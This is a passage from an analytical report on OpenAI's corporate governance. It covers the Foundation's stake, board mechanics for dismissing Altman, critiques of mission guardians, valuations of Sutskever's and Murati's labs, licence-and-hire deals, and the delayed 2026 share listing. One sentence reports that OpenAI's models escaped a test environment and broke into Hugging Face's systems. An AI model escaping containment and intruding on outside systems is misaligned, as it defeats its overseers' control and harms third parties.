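The nonprofit took a fixed share of the company in place of a claim that would have paid mostly if OpenAI became extremely profitable. David Schizer calculated for Musk's lawsuit that the old caps would have given the nonprofit about $6 billion of the first $275 billion paid out and everything beyond that.

If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the old claim would have given the nonprofit about $731 billion, while a 26 per cent share would give it $260 billion. The new claim is worth more than the old one only if the total payout is below about $363 billion. These figures exclude later investors and the 20 per cent annual increase in the caps. Four years of such increases would raise the threshold to more than $750 billion.

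The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion and its share rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards rapid growth, which might influence the directors when they decide whether to delay a model.

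### A second attempt to dismiss Altman

Today, OpenAI's board would normally decide whether to dismiss Altman, who is one of its nine members. If everyone voted and a simple majority were enough, five of the other eight would have to agree. In 2023 the board had six members, and dismissing him required the support of four of the other five.

If the company's board refused to carry out a dismissal, the Foundation could replace its members with people willing to do so. This would take six of the Foundation's 11 votes. Kolter and Christiano, the two independent members, could help a divided Foundation board reach that majority, but they would also need the votes of four of the eight directors, other than Altman, who sit on both boards.

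Shareholders who supported Altman could remove up to three of the company's nine directors, but only with a two-thirds majority. When the new structure began, Microsoft owned about 36 per cent of the shares outside the Foundation (27 out of 74), enough to block a removal by itself. If the February 2026 round reduced existing holdings proportionally and Microsoft bought no more shares, its voting power fell to about 30 per cent, too little to block a removal alone.

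Removing the directors would not protect Altman for long if the Foundation's majority held together, because that majority could appoint replacements with the same views. Shareholders could delay his dismissal or make it more embarrassing, but they could not choose the chief executive.

A lawsuit would also be difficult. If the directors acted on safety grounds, they would have to ignore shareholders' losses. It would be hard to say whether the 2023 case fell under safety, because Sutskever's memo was mainly about dishonesty but also argued that Altman's conduct made safe development harder. For decisions outside safety, Delaware law protects directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. A board that relied on an unchecked memo might struggle to show that it was informed.

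The safety committee gives directors a less drastic option than removing Altman, which the 2023 board did not have in this form. If directors distrusted his account of a model, the committee could delay the release until it had better evidence. But it could not make him more candid about other matters, and it would need reliable information from inside the company to know when to act.

None of these rules would have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023. Rival labs could do the same now, and employees have ordinary shares whose value might fall sharply after a dismissal. OpenAI has more suppliers than it did then, so it is less exposed to a decision by Microsoft alone, but its computing bills are much larger. A dismissal that delayed the next funding round could put those payments at risk, even if the courts upheld the directors' decision.

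To remove Altman, a new board would therefore need to make many of the preparations that its predecessor neglected, such as finding a credible successor and getting private assurances from major investors. These would be hard to arrange in secret because Altman sits on both boards. The restructuring preserved the directors' authority over him but did little to make that authority easier to use.

### Why guardians may do too much

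Fried and Reiter consider these directors a continuing risk. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it cannot easily reward guardians for pursuing the mission well, because it has no similar measure of benefit to humanity. If investors cannot dismiss them either, guardians can make costly decisions without bearing the losses. Fried and Reiter fear "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also end up further from achieving the mission.

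The main example is Ben & Jerry's. In 2000, Unilever accepted a board to protect the company's social mission. Nine of its 11 members were independent and chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades, and the board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

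By 2021 Ben & Jerry's board wanted to stop sales in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not stop selling there, because Israeli law forbids businesses to discriminate between customers by location. In July Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the brand would stay in Israel under another arrangement. The independent directors publicly disowned that statement.

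Zinger sued amid the boycotts and divestments that followed. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. This made him an owner instead of a licensee, although the directors had wanted to end his sales. The directors sued Unilever that summer and again in 2024. Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. Some of the former directors are challenging these changes in court.

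Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors threatened the investors' interests by firing Altman, and then three of the four who voted against him lost their seats while he kept his job. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter describe as among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the attempt to remove Altman may have made OpenAI less safe.

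Foundations control many companies without this kind of conflict. Charitable trustees control the chocolate maker Hershey and use its profits to support a school. A foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and spends its income on research and other good causes. Both need their companies to make money. OpenAI's Foundation benefits from profits too, but its mission may require it to reject a profitable product.

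Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis soon. OpenAI's current directors were probably chosen because they would behave differently from their predecessors, and engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor. Other labs have also caught up, so holding back OpenAI's work would do less to protect the public. But they expect the risk to grow over decades as new directors join and new political disputes arise. "You have to look beyond who are the people there now", Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

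### How strong the argument is

The Ben & Jerry's case shows that guardians can start a fight they cannot win. It is weaker evidence that the directors had too much power, because Unilever controlled the chief executive, the contracts and the assets, and could therefore override them. With more power, the directors might have achieved their goal of ending the Israeli sales, although that could have harmed Unilever even more.

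The size of that cost is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results in that period. Its chief executive later left after the dispute over Israel and a failed attempt to buy a healthcare business. Fried also discloses a possible interest, because he acted as an expert in a private arbitration that arose from one of the disputes he writes about.

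Much of the danger to OpenAI's investors came from the reaction to Altman's dismissal. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives and can misjudge how staff will respond. The trial testimony was mostly about Altman's honesty, which makes it harder to say that the directors were pursuing safety and achieved the opposite. Sutskever and Murati might also have left if the board had not dismissed him.

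The scholars acknowledge how few cases they have. Only two of the companies had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a crisis. But even if the true risk were only one in two, both would fail a quarter of the time. The two companies had also operated with both guardians and investors for a combined total of about 25 years before their crises. The record therefore supports taking the risk seriously, but it cannot show how likely another failure is.

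Their choice of cases is another difficulty. They include only companies whose missions were understood from the start to conflict sharply with investors' interests. Yet they say nobody in 2000 would have imagined Ben & Jerry's directors fighting Unilever over Israel. If a mission that once looked manageable can lead to serious conflict, some of the foundation-controlled companies they exclude, many of which have prospered, may belong in the comparison.

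The more common criticism is that guardians give in to financial pressure. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar whom Fried and Reiter cite, argued after the 2023 crisis that even creative structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive when a company needs so much capital. OpenAI's December 2024 plan strongly supports this view. The nonprofit's own directors proposed to give up control while investors were making funds conditional on a restructuring, and two public officials had to stop them.

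Events since the restructuring also suggest that guardians may do too little. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard about earlier failures. The two delays Kolter described show that the committee has some influence, but delaying a release is much easier than permanently blocking a profitable one.

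The two criticisms are compatible. In November 2023 the directors took a drastic step without adequate preparation, then retreated within five days when staff and Microsoft opposed them. Guardians who cannot be dismissed may act rashly, and if they depend on investors and employees, they may be unable to follow through. Letting investors remove them, as Anthropic has done, would reduce the risk of rash action but make it harder for them to follow through.

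Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Under the California agreement, OpenAI needs the attorney general's written consent to end its commitments.

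## Labs and deals priced on particular people, 2024 to 2026

Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and each started a new company. Investors valued each company at more than $10 billion before it had sold anything. Over the same period, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent heavily to hire the leaders of three start-ups without buying the companies outright. These deals are the closest thing to a market price for AI leaders, though the buyers were also paying for other things.

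### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. SSI's only aim is to build safe AI that far exceeds human abilities, and it did not plan to sell anything soon. In September 2024 it had ten employees and raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, or about $500 million per employee. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new safety-focused AI startup SSI raises $1 billion* described this as a sign that some investors would still make "outsized bets on exceptional talent".

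McKay reported in *Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Raises Another $2B at $32B Valuation* that by April 2025 SSI had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, still with no product or public roadmap. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributed investors' interest to Sutskever's track record and the company's unusual approach.

SSI's $32 billion valuation was based on a $2 billion investment, which bought about 6 per cent of the company if the valuation included the new money. Start-up investors usually get preferred shares, which return their money before founders and staff receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. A headline valuation values every share at the price of these safer ones, so it tends to overstate what the company is worth.

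A high valuation also doesn't require much confidence in the leader. Suppose SSI will be worth $1 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If we ignore the years of waiting, a 3.2 per cent chance of success justifies a price of $32 billion. If the chance under a less admired scientist were 2 per cent, the company would be worth $20 billion. Sutskever would then account for $12 billion of the value, even though investors put his chance of failure at about 97 per cent.

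Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, but Sutskever refused. Gross, a co-founder, left that June and joined Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. Nvidia nevertheless announced a "substantial" investment in SSI in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI still had no revenue but said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

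Press reports put the investment at $5 billion. The Chinese technology site 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), reported that Nvidia made the deal after closely examining SSI's secret research. Nvidia therefore had more evidence than Sutskever's reputation. It also had a reason to invest that most investors lack, because SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

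Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had more than 50 employees and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, the fund manager Gavin Baker, expected a first language model within days. SSI does not appear to have released one publicly by early December.

### Thinking Machines Lab

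Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* lists five co-founders: Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. In July the company, which had no revenue or products, sold investors about a sixth of its equity for about $2 billion, at a valuation of $12 billion. A news report, *Mira Murati’s AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12 billion*, described the round as evidence of Murati's ability to attract investors.

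Thinking Machines' investors accepted very little control. Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. The other directors therefore cannot dismiss her the way OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The founders' shares also carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary ones, according to an encyclopedia article, *Thinking Machines Lab*. Founders who owned 5 per cent of the company would have about 84 per cent of the votes.

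Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, but Gioino reported that neither it nor SSI has mission guardians. In June 2026, Murati publicly argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). The Thinking Machines board has less power over Murati as chief executive than OpenAI's board had over its chief executive in 2023.

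The company's first product, Tinker, lets researchers adapt existing AI models without managing the computers themselves. In November 2025 the company was reportedly seeking $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. By then Tulloch had left for Meta. In January 2026 Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz, as eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* reported. Half of the six founders had left within a year. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) presented the departures as part of a fierce contest for AI researchers. Murati's voting rights protect her job but don't let her stop colleagues from leaving.

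Nvidia agreed in March to invest an undisclosed sum in Thinking Machines and supply it with a very large amount of computing power. In July, Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, which anyone can download. The lab admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and said it had built it for businesses to adapt, according to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026).

The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported in September that the company was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion before new money. The round could reach $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). The company was still preparing the round in November, when a Russian business site reported that a third of the team had left, some for Meta (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора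 OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*).

A $40 billion valuation would be more than three times the July 2025 figure, despite the loss of half the founders. Investors may always have been paying for Murati and not her co-founders. But by late 2026 the company also had a product, a model and a supply of chips, and investors were paying more for AI companies in general. OpenAI's valuation rose two and a half times between October 2025 and November 2026. The $40 billion figure is also below the $50 billion Thinking Machines sought a year earlier, before Zoph and Metz left.

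### How licence-and-hire deals work

A large company that wants a start-up's leader can simply offer that person a job. But the start-up's investors would lose much of what they had paid for, and might sue. In a *licence-and-hire deal*, the large company pays the start-up as well, usually in these steps:

1. The buyer agrees terms with the start-up's leaders and offers jobs to them and to selected staff.
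2. It pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others.
3. The start-up gives some or all of the money to its investors, and sometimes to employees who own shares.
4. The start-up continues as a separate company under a new leader, with its remaining staff, products and customers.

In March 2024, four months after offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the chatbot company Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, with $620 million for a licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

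In August 2024, Google then made a deal with Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with about 30 colleagues, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion.

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies the labelled data that labs use to train models. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, and several of his colleagues moved with him.

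| | Inflection and Microsoft | Character.AI and Google | Scale AI and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported payment | About $650 million | About $2.7 billion | $14.3 billion |
| What the buyer received | Most of the staff and a licence | The founders, about 30 others and a licence | The chief executive, a few others and a 49 per cent stake |
| Who was paid | Investors reportedly recovered at least what they had put in | Investors, at a company value of $2.5 billion, and founders | Existing shareholders, including staff |
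| What stayed behind | A small company that turned from consumers to business customers | The chatbot service and most of the staff | Most of the business, under a new chief executive |

All three companies survived, but in a weaker position. Character.AI stopped trying to build its own leading models. Scale lost work from Google and OpenAI, which did not want a supplier so close to Meta, and laid off about 200 employees the following month.

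### Why the payments are not the price of a leader

Dividing Microsoft's $650 million among 70 employees gives about $9 million each. Google's payment comes to more than $80 million for each person who moved. These averages are poor estimates of what Suleyman or Shazeer was worth to the buyers, who surely valued the leaders more than the rest of the team, and both payments included a licence. They also exclude what the leaders earned from their new employers.

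Investors valued Inflection at $4 billion in 2023, but Microsoft paid only about a sixth of that for a licence and most of the team. If the valuation rested mainly on Suleyman and his colleagues, investors had either overestimated them or failed to secure the right to be paid when they left. By contrast, Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023, and its investors received two and a half times that amount.

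The Character.AI deal is the best evidence of a high price paid for one person. The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Google was therefore paying for his technical skill, and it had less reason to pay for his record of running a business because it did not buy Character.AI.

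Scale's previous valuation was $13.8 billion, which would make a 49 per cent stake worth about $6.8 billion. Meta paid $7.5 billion more than that. If Scale's value had not changed, the extra $7.5 billion would cover Wang, the colleagues who moved with him, and any commercial benefits to Meta. But Scale's revenue had been growing, so some of the extra money probably reflected a more valuable business. Meta's purchase also drove away some of Scale's customers, which a buyer interested only in the stake would have tried to avoid.

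Buyers were also paying for speed. In the United States, companies must notify the competition authorities before large purchases of voting shares or assets. They must then wait, usually for 30 days, or longer if officials investigate. Hiring people, taking a non-exclusive licence and buying non-voting shares generally do not trigger this rule. A buyer racing to develop AI may pay more to get a team at once than to own a company after a year of review.

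Authorities can still examine these deals afterwards. In September 2024 the UK's CMA decided that the combination of hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology counted as a merger it could review. It approved the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. US officials reportedly looked into the Microsoft and Google deals too. If more authorities adopt the CMA's view, companies will save less time by structuring deals this way, and future payments may better reflect the value of the people.

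Licence-and-hire deals also limit what mission guardians can do, because guardians may be able to veto a sale of the company but cannot stop its staff from taking other jobs. The payment makes the departures easier for investors to accept, since they get money back without needing the guardians' consent to a merger.

### One founder in control: xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 researchers, to compete with OpenAI and Google. The company began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to the public benefit corporation, but had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for putting profit ahead of its mission. No independent body could have stopped him from making xAI an ordinary company.

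Investors put $6 billion into xAI that month at a valuation of about $24 billion, and another $20 billion in January 2026 at a reported $230 billion. Much of this money paid for data centres. Six of the 11 co-founders had left by February 2026, and the rest reportedly followed by the end of March. The valuation rose almost tenfold while the original research team was breaking up, which suggests that investors were relying on Musk and his ability to build computing capacity quickly.

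Musk merged xAI with his social network, X, in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026. The second merger reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's valuation is poor evidence of its worth, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. The AI business, now called SpaceXAI, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. Through the merger, SpaceX's shareholders also inherited legal claims that the company estimated could cost about $530 million, Moneywise reported.

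After the merger, SpaceX's prospectus described its dependence on one leader in unusual detail. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX called itself "highly dependent" on Musk and warned that it might take a long time to find a successor who could keep the market's confidence. The company has no life insurance on him to cover its losses if he dies. He also works there only part-time, since he runs Tesla and is involved in several other businesses.

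Musk may compete with SpaceX, and its charter allows him to take some business opportunities elsewhere without offering them to it first. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) noted that his outside activities, including his work on the US government's DOGE cost-cutting project, could endanger SpaceX's government contracts.

The warnings alone do not prove that SpaceX would fail without Musk, because prospectuses list every risk a company can think of, partly to protect it from lawsuits. His pay package is stronger evidence that the board wants to keep him. It includes 1 billion shares that he will earn only if SpaceX meets a series of market-value targets and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million depend on further market-value targets and on building enormous data centres beyond Earth. He must still be working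 for SpaceX when it meets these targets.

Musk can already vote with these shares, although he has not earned them. Each carries ten votes, so together they account for about a fifth of all votes, excluding any new shares sold in the offering. The Miami Herald put Musk's share of the votes at 85.1 per cent before the offering. Fortune (2026) reported that he had 79 per cent of the votes and 42 per cent of the shares. Leaving out the unearned shares would reduce the Herald's figure to about 81 per cent, which may explain much of the difference.

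With either figure, other shareholders cannot remove Musk. Holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board as a separate group, and he owns more than nine-tenths of those shares. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and other pension officials objected that investors would bear most of the financial risk while Musk kept control. At Tesla, where he held only about a fifth of the shares, his power depended much more on other shareholders' belief that he was irreplaceable than it does at SpaceX.

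Musk has used this control to take his AI business in directions that an ordinary board might have questioned. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At $15 billion a year, the deal is worth about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The deal may be a sensible use of expensive equipment, but it also suggests that Musk has found it easier to earn revenue from data centres than from xAI's models.

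### Founder control at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg has had similar power at Meta since the company, then called Facebook, listed its shares in 2012. His special shares also carry ten votes each, so he has about 61 per cent of the votes with roughly 13 per cent of the shares. Most of Meta's other shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg can defeat those proposals alone.

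In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds while Zuckerberg spent billions on virtual reality, and one prominent investor publicly urged him to cut back. He reduced other costs but continued with the project, which has lost tens of billions of dollars. The share price later recovered, largely because of advertising. Zuckerberg's control of Meta as its founder let him persist with an unpopular investment. It also helped him pay $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale within weeks of deciding that Meta's AI work had fallen behind.

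### What the prices show about ability to execute

Investors in SSI and Thinking Machines had good reason to value the founders' research. Sutskever and Murati had helped develop some of the most important AI systems of the past decade. But they did that work at OpenAI, where other people raised much of the money and thousands of processors were already available. When investors first priced the startups, it was uncertain whether the two could build a company.

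Later rounds provide little independent check on earlier valuations, because new investors can see what earlier ones paid and may treat a high valuation as a sign of quality. The price Nvidia pays is even harder to interpret, because the company can recover some of its investment through chip sales. A valuation set by customers, or by a buyer with no other interest in the deal, would be more informative.

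Results are a better test. Thinking Machines has released a product and a model, which shows Murati can lead a team to a launch, but it has lost half its founders and a reported third of its staff. SSI has kept to its plan of doing research first, and its success depends on work that outsiders can't yet judge. Musk has raised money and built data centres exceptionally fast, but the researchers who founded xAI with him have left, and the AI business made large losses.

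Neither Gross's exit from SSI nor the loss of xAI's co-founders prevented a higher price or a large new investment. The leader stayed in each case, which is consistent with investors backing one particular person. None of these companies has yet lost its leader, so their prices can't show what they would be worth without that person. Inflection did lose its leader, and it had to give up its original business.

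### Whether founder control protects a mission

A founder whom investors cannot dismiss is free to put research or safety ahead of early sales. At a listed company with impatient shareholders, Sutskever would have found it much harder to spend two years without a product. Founders who care about safety may reasonably distrust outside directors, especially after OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman.

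But a founder with voting control still needs to raise money for computing, and is therefore exposed to the funding threats that Weiss described. The reported pressure on Sutskever to show progress may be an early sign of this.

Founder control also leaves founders free to abandon earlier commitments. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing AI models openly was good for the world, then wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it released. He may have had sound safety reasons, but no one at Meta could have held him to his earlier position. Likewise, no one at xAI could have stopped Musk from dropping the company's public-benefit status.

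Independent guardians are supposed to resist such changes, but OpenAI's guardians proposed giving up control in 2024, and two attorneys general had to intervene. A founder who holds most of the votes and has no binding mission faces no comparable check, so investors and the public have to rely on that founder's character and on ordinary law.

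## Investor doubts about Altman and OpenAI's delayed share sale, 2026

OpenAI had expected to list its shares in 2026. It filed confidentially with the US securities regulator in June, then put the listing off until 2027. In early December it was still looking for money to complete a private funding round. Earlier in the year, some shareholders had privately asked whether Altman should lead a listed company.

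### Bret Taylor as an alternative

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some shareholders doubted Altman was the right person to lead OpenAI through a listing and had suggested Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, as a possible successor. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) retold the Journal's account. The Journal did not name these shareholders, so it is unclear how many there were, how much of OpenAI they owned, or whether they acted on their doubts. OpenAI's major investors still backed Altman, which suggests the doubters were mostly smaller shareholders.

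Taylor said he saw every day "why Sam is so uniquely qualified to be leading this company". The remark is weak evidence of what the directors thought privately, because shareholders had just proposed Taylor, the chair, as Altman's replacement, and he had little choice but to support Altman publicly. It did make replacing Altman quickly more awkward, because Taylor would have had to explain what had changed.

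Altman had given the doubters some grounds for concern when he said on a podcast in December 2025 that he was "zero percent" excited about running a listed company. He added that he was in some ways excited for OpenAI to be listed, but thought it might be "really annoying".

The shareholders could not make Taylor chief executive themselves, because the Foundation appoints the directors. Their suggestion could still help a board that wanted to replace Altman. Neither of the interim chief executives in November 2023 had calmed the staff. A successor whom some investors already prefer would make dismissing Altman less risky, since fewer people would expect the company to collapse.

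### What Altman owns instead of OpenAI shares

The Journal's report dealt mainly with Altman's investments outside OpenAI. He holds no direct equity in the company, which paid him a $66,000 salary in 2024. Much of his wealth is in other companies. He has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which have done business with OpenAI. He has also pledged start-up shares to secure a JPMorgan credit line and used the borrowed money to make more investments.

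Listed companies usually restrict their top executives' outside investments and pay them largely in shares, so that executives gain when shareholders do. Altman's lack of OpenAI shares once reassured people who feared he would put profit before the mission, but for potential investors it means he might gain more from OpenAI's contract with a start-up he has invested in than from OpenAI's success.

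The largest case concerns Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has held shares since 2014. Helion was short of cash and behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough when Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in its next funding round. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Ignoring dilution from the new shares, a 1 per cent stake would have risen in value from less than $60 million to about $350 million.

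Altman took no part in the formal decision, but his proposal still made some employees uneasy, and those who reviewed it doubted the technology would work. Some stayed out of an internal channel for discussing the deal because they feared their messages might become evidence in a lawsuit.

OpenAI declined to invest but signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion has cited this contract to potential investors. By April the company was seeking $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, with Thrive Capital likely to lead the round. Even at that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth more than twice what it was before. He left Helion's board in March.

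In the summer of 2025 Altman also approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office. The pitch included building data centres in space, an idea that Altman publicly called "ridiculous" the following February. After the Journal asked about the talks, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. OpenAI did back Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped to start. He sits on its board but owns no shares.

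The accounts of the Stoke talks and of employees' worries about Helion come largely from unnamed sources. It is partly reassuring that OpenAI turned down the Helion investment its chief executive had proposed. But although Altman stayed out of the final decision, he had already influenced what his colleagues were considering, and Helion still gained a useful contract.

Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt he had disclosed too little for them to judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The new board tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and created an audit committee, but never published the details. A listing would force OpenAI to disclose more about potential conflicts, since listed US companies must tell shareholders about significant transactions in which their executives have an interest.

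### Friar's caution and the unnamed "Key Personnel"

Press reports in the spring also said that Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, disagreed over how soon to list and how much to spend. According to a Business Today headline from this period, Friar flagged financial risks that might rule out a listing in 2026. OpenAI's leaders denied a rift. The company ended up with the slower timetable. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*, reported that Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth held. The company's projected computing needs rose by more than 40 per cent between February and July, so it did not become more cautious about spending.

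OpenAI was also short of senior managers. Fidji Simo, its top product executive, had told staff in March to treat Anthropic's success as a warning and to concentrate on professional and business users. She went on medical leave in April, less than a year after joining. Unlike some earlier exits, her absence did not involve a dispute, but it left OpenAI without an experienced manager while it was preparing to list. Simo named four executives, not including Altman, to cover her work. OpenAI said that he was concentrating on research, securing computing capacity and fundraising, so he was in charge of persuading investors even though some shareholders doubted him.

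OpenAI said little about this dependence when it sought money in early 2026. In a document for prospective investors, obtained by CNBC, the company wrote that its success relied on "Key Personnel", but it did not name Altman or any of his colleagues. The document had a long risk section, similar to that of a prospectus, with a separate heading for Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". OpenAI also listed about $665 billion of estimated computing commitments through 2030, a possible conflict over Taiwan that could cut off chips, three lawsuits by Musk or xAI, and at least 14 by ChatGPT users or their families.

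By contrast, SpaceX and Anthropic both named their chief executives among the risks in their prospectuses. OpenAI's omission of Altman is weak evidence that it thought it could manage without him, since its lawyers may have preferred a general phrase in a private document. A prospectus would face closer scrutiny, and OpenAI would struggle to omit Altman from one because his dismissal nearly led most of its staff to quit.

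### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

The first of Musk's cases went to trial that spring, and he lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. The deadline for bringing a claim often runs from when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm, and a late claim fails whatever its merits. OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, but the legal battle with Musk began only in 2024.

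A victory for Musk might have reopened the restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares. Few people would want to buy shares that a court might later cancel or change. The verdict removed most of that risk, unless an appeal succeeds, and OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares the next month.

The verdict helped Altman less than it helped the company, because it did not settle whether he is honest, and any investor can now read what former colleagues said about his honesty under oath. OpenAI also still faced the other lawsuits by Musk and xAI that it had described to investors in March.

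### Why OpenAI put off its listing

By late June, more than two months before Altman gave safety as the reason for the delay, OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. 金融界's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026) attributes this to a New York Times report citing three people involved in the company's discussions. OpenAI had hired banks and lawyers, aiming to list in the third or fourth quarter. Altman had pressed them to find a way to a $1 trillion valuation, compared with $730 billion in the February round.

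SpaceX then raised more than $85 billion in its listing. Its shares rose to $202 but fell about 24 per cent in less than two weeks, to $153 by 25 June. OpenAI's advisers warned that small investors might not be eager for OpenAI's shares. They offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one. He replied that he would not consider anything below $1 trillion, according to one person who had discussed the matter with him. OpenAI declined to comment. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the prospect of a delay hurt SoftBank and the banks.

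On 11 September Altman gave a different explanation, telling Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and citing "everything happening with safety". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. That week Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within a few years. Altman said OpenAI had much to do on safety and on cooperation with governments, and was "happy to be able to do that as a private company", according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*.

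His argument makes sense, but the order of events shows that safety was not the original reason for the delay. A listed company that stopped training its best models would probably see its share price fall the same day, which might make its executives hesitate to stop. But OpenAI's executives had already favoured a delay in June because of the market, and in August Friar made the date depend on growth. Anthropic faced the same public alarm in September. Amodei warned that AI development needed to slow down, but his company still listed two months later.

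Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, she noted, and would now have to wait longer to cash out. Altman had a reason to prefer the safety explanation, because admitting that the market might not value OpenAI at $1 trillion would have weakened him in the next negotiation, though he may also have believed it. Nine days after the interview, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

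### The autumn fundraising

Because OpenAI stayed private, it had to keep raising money from private investors. It did so easily in March, when it completed a $122 billion round. Raising money in the autumn was much harder, and reports conflict on how much it raised then.

| Date in 2026 | Reported position | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
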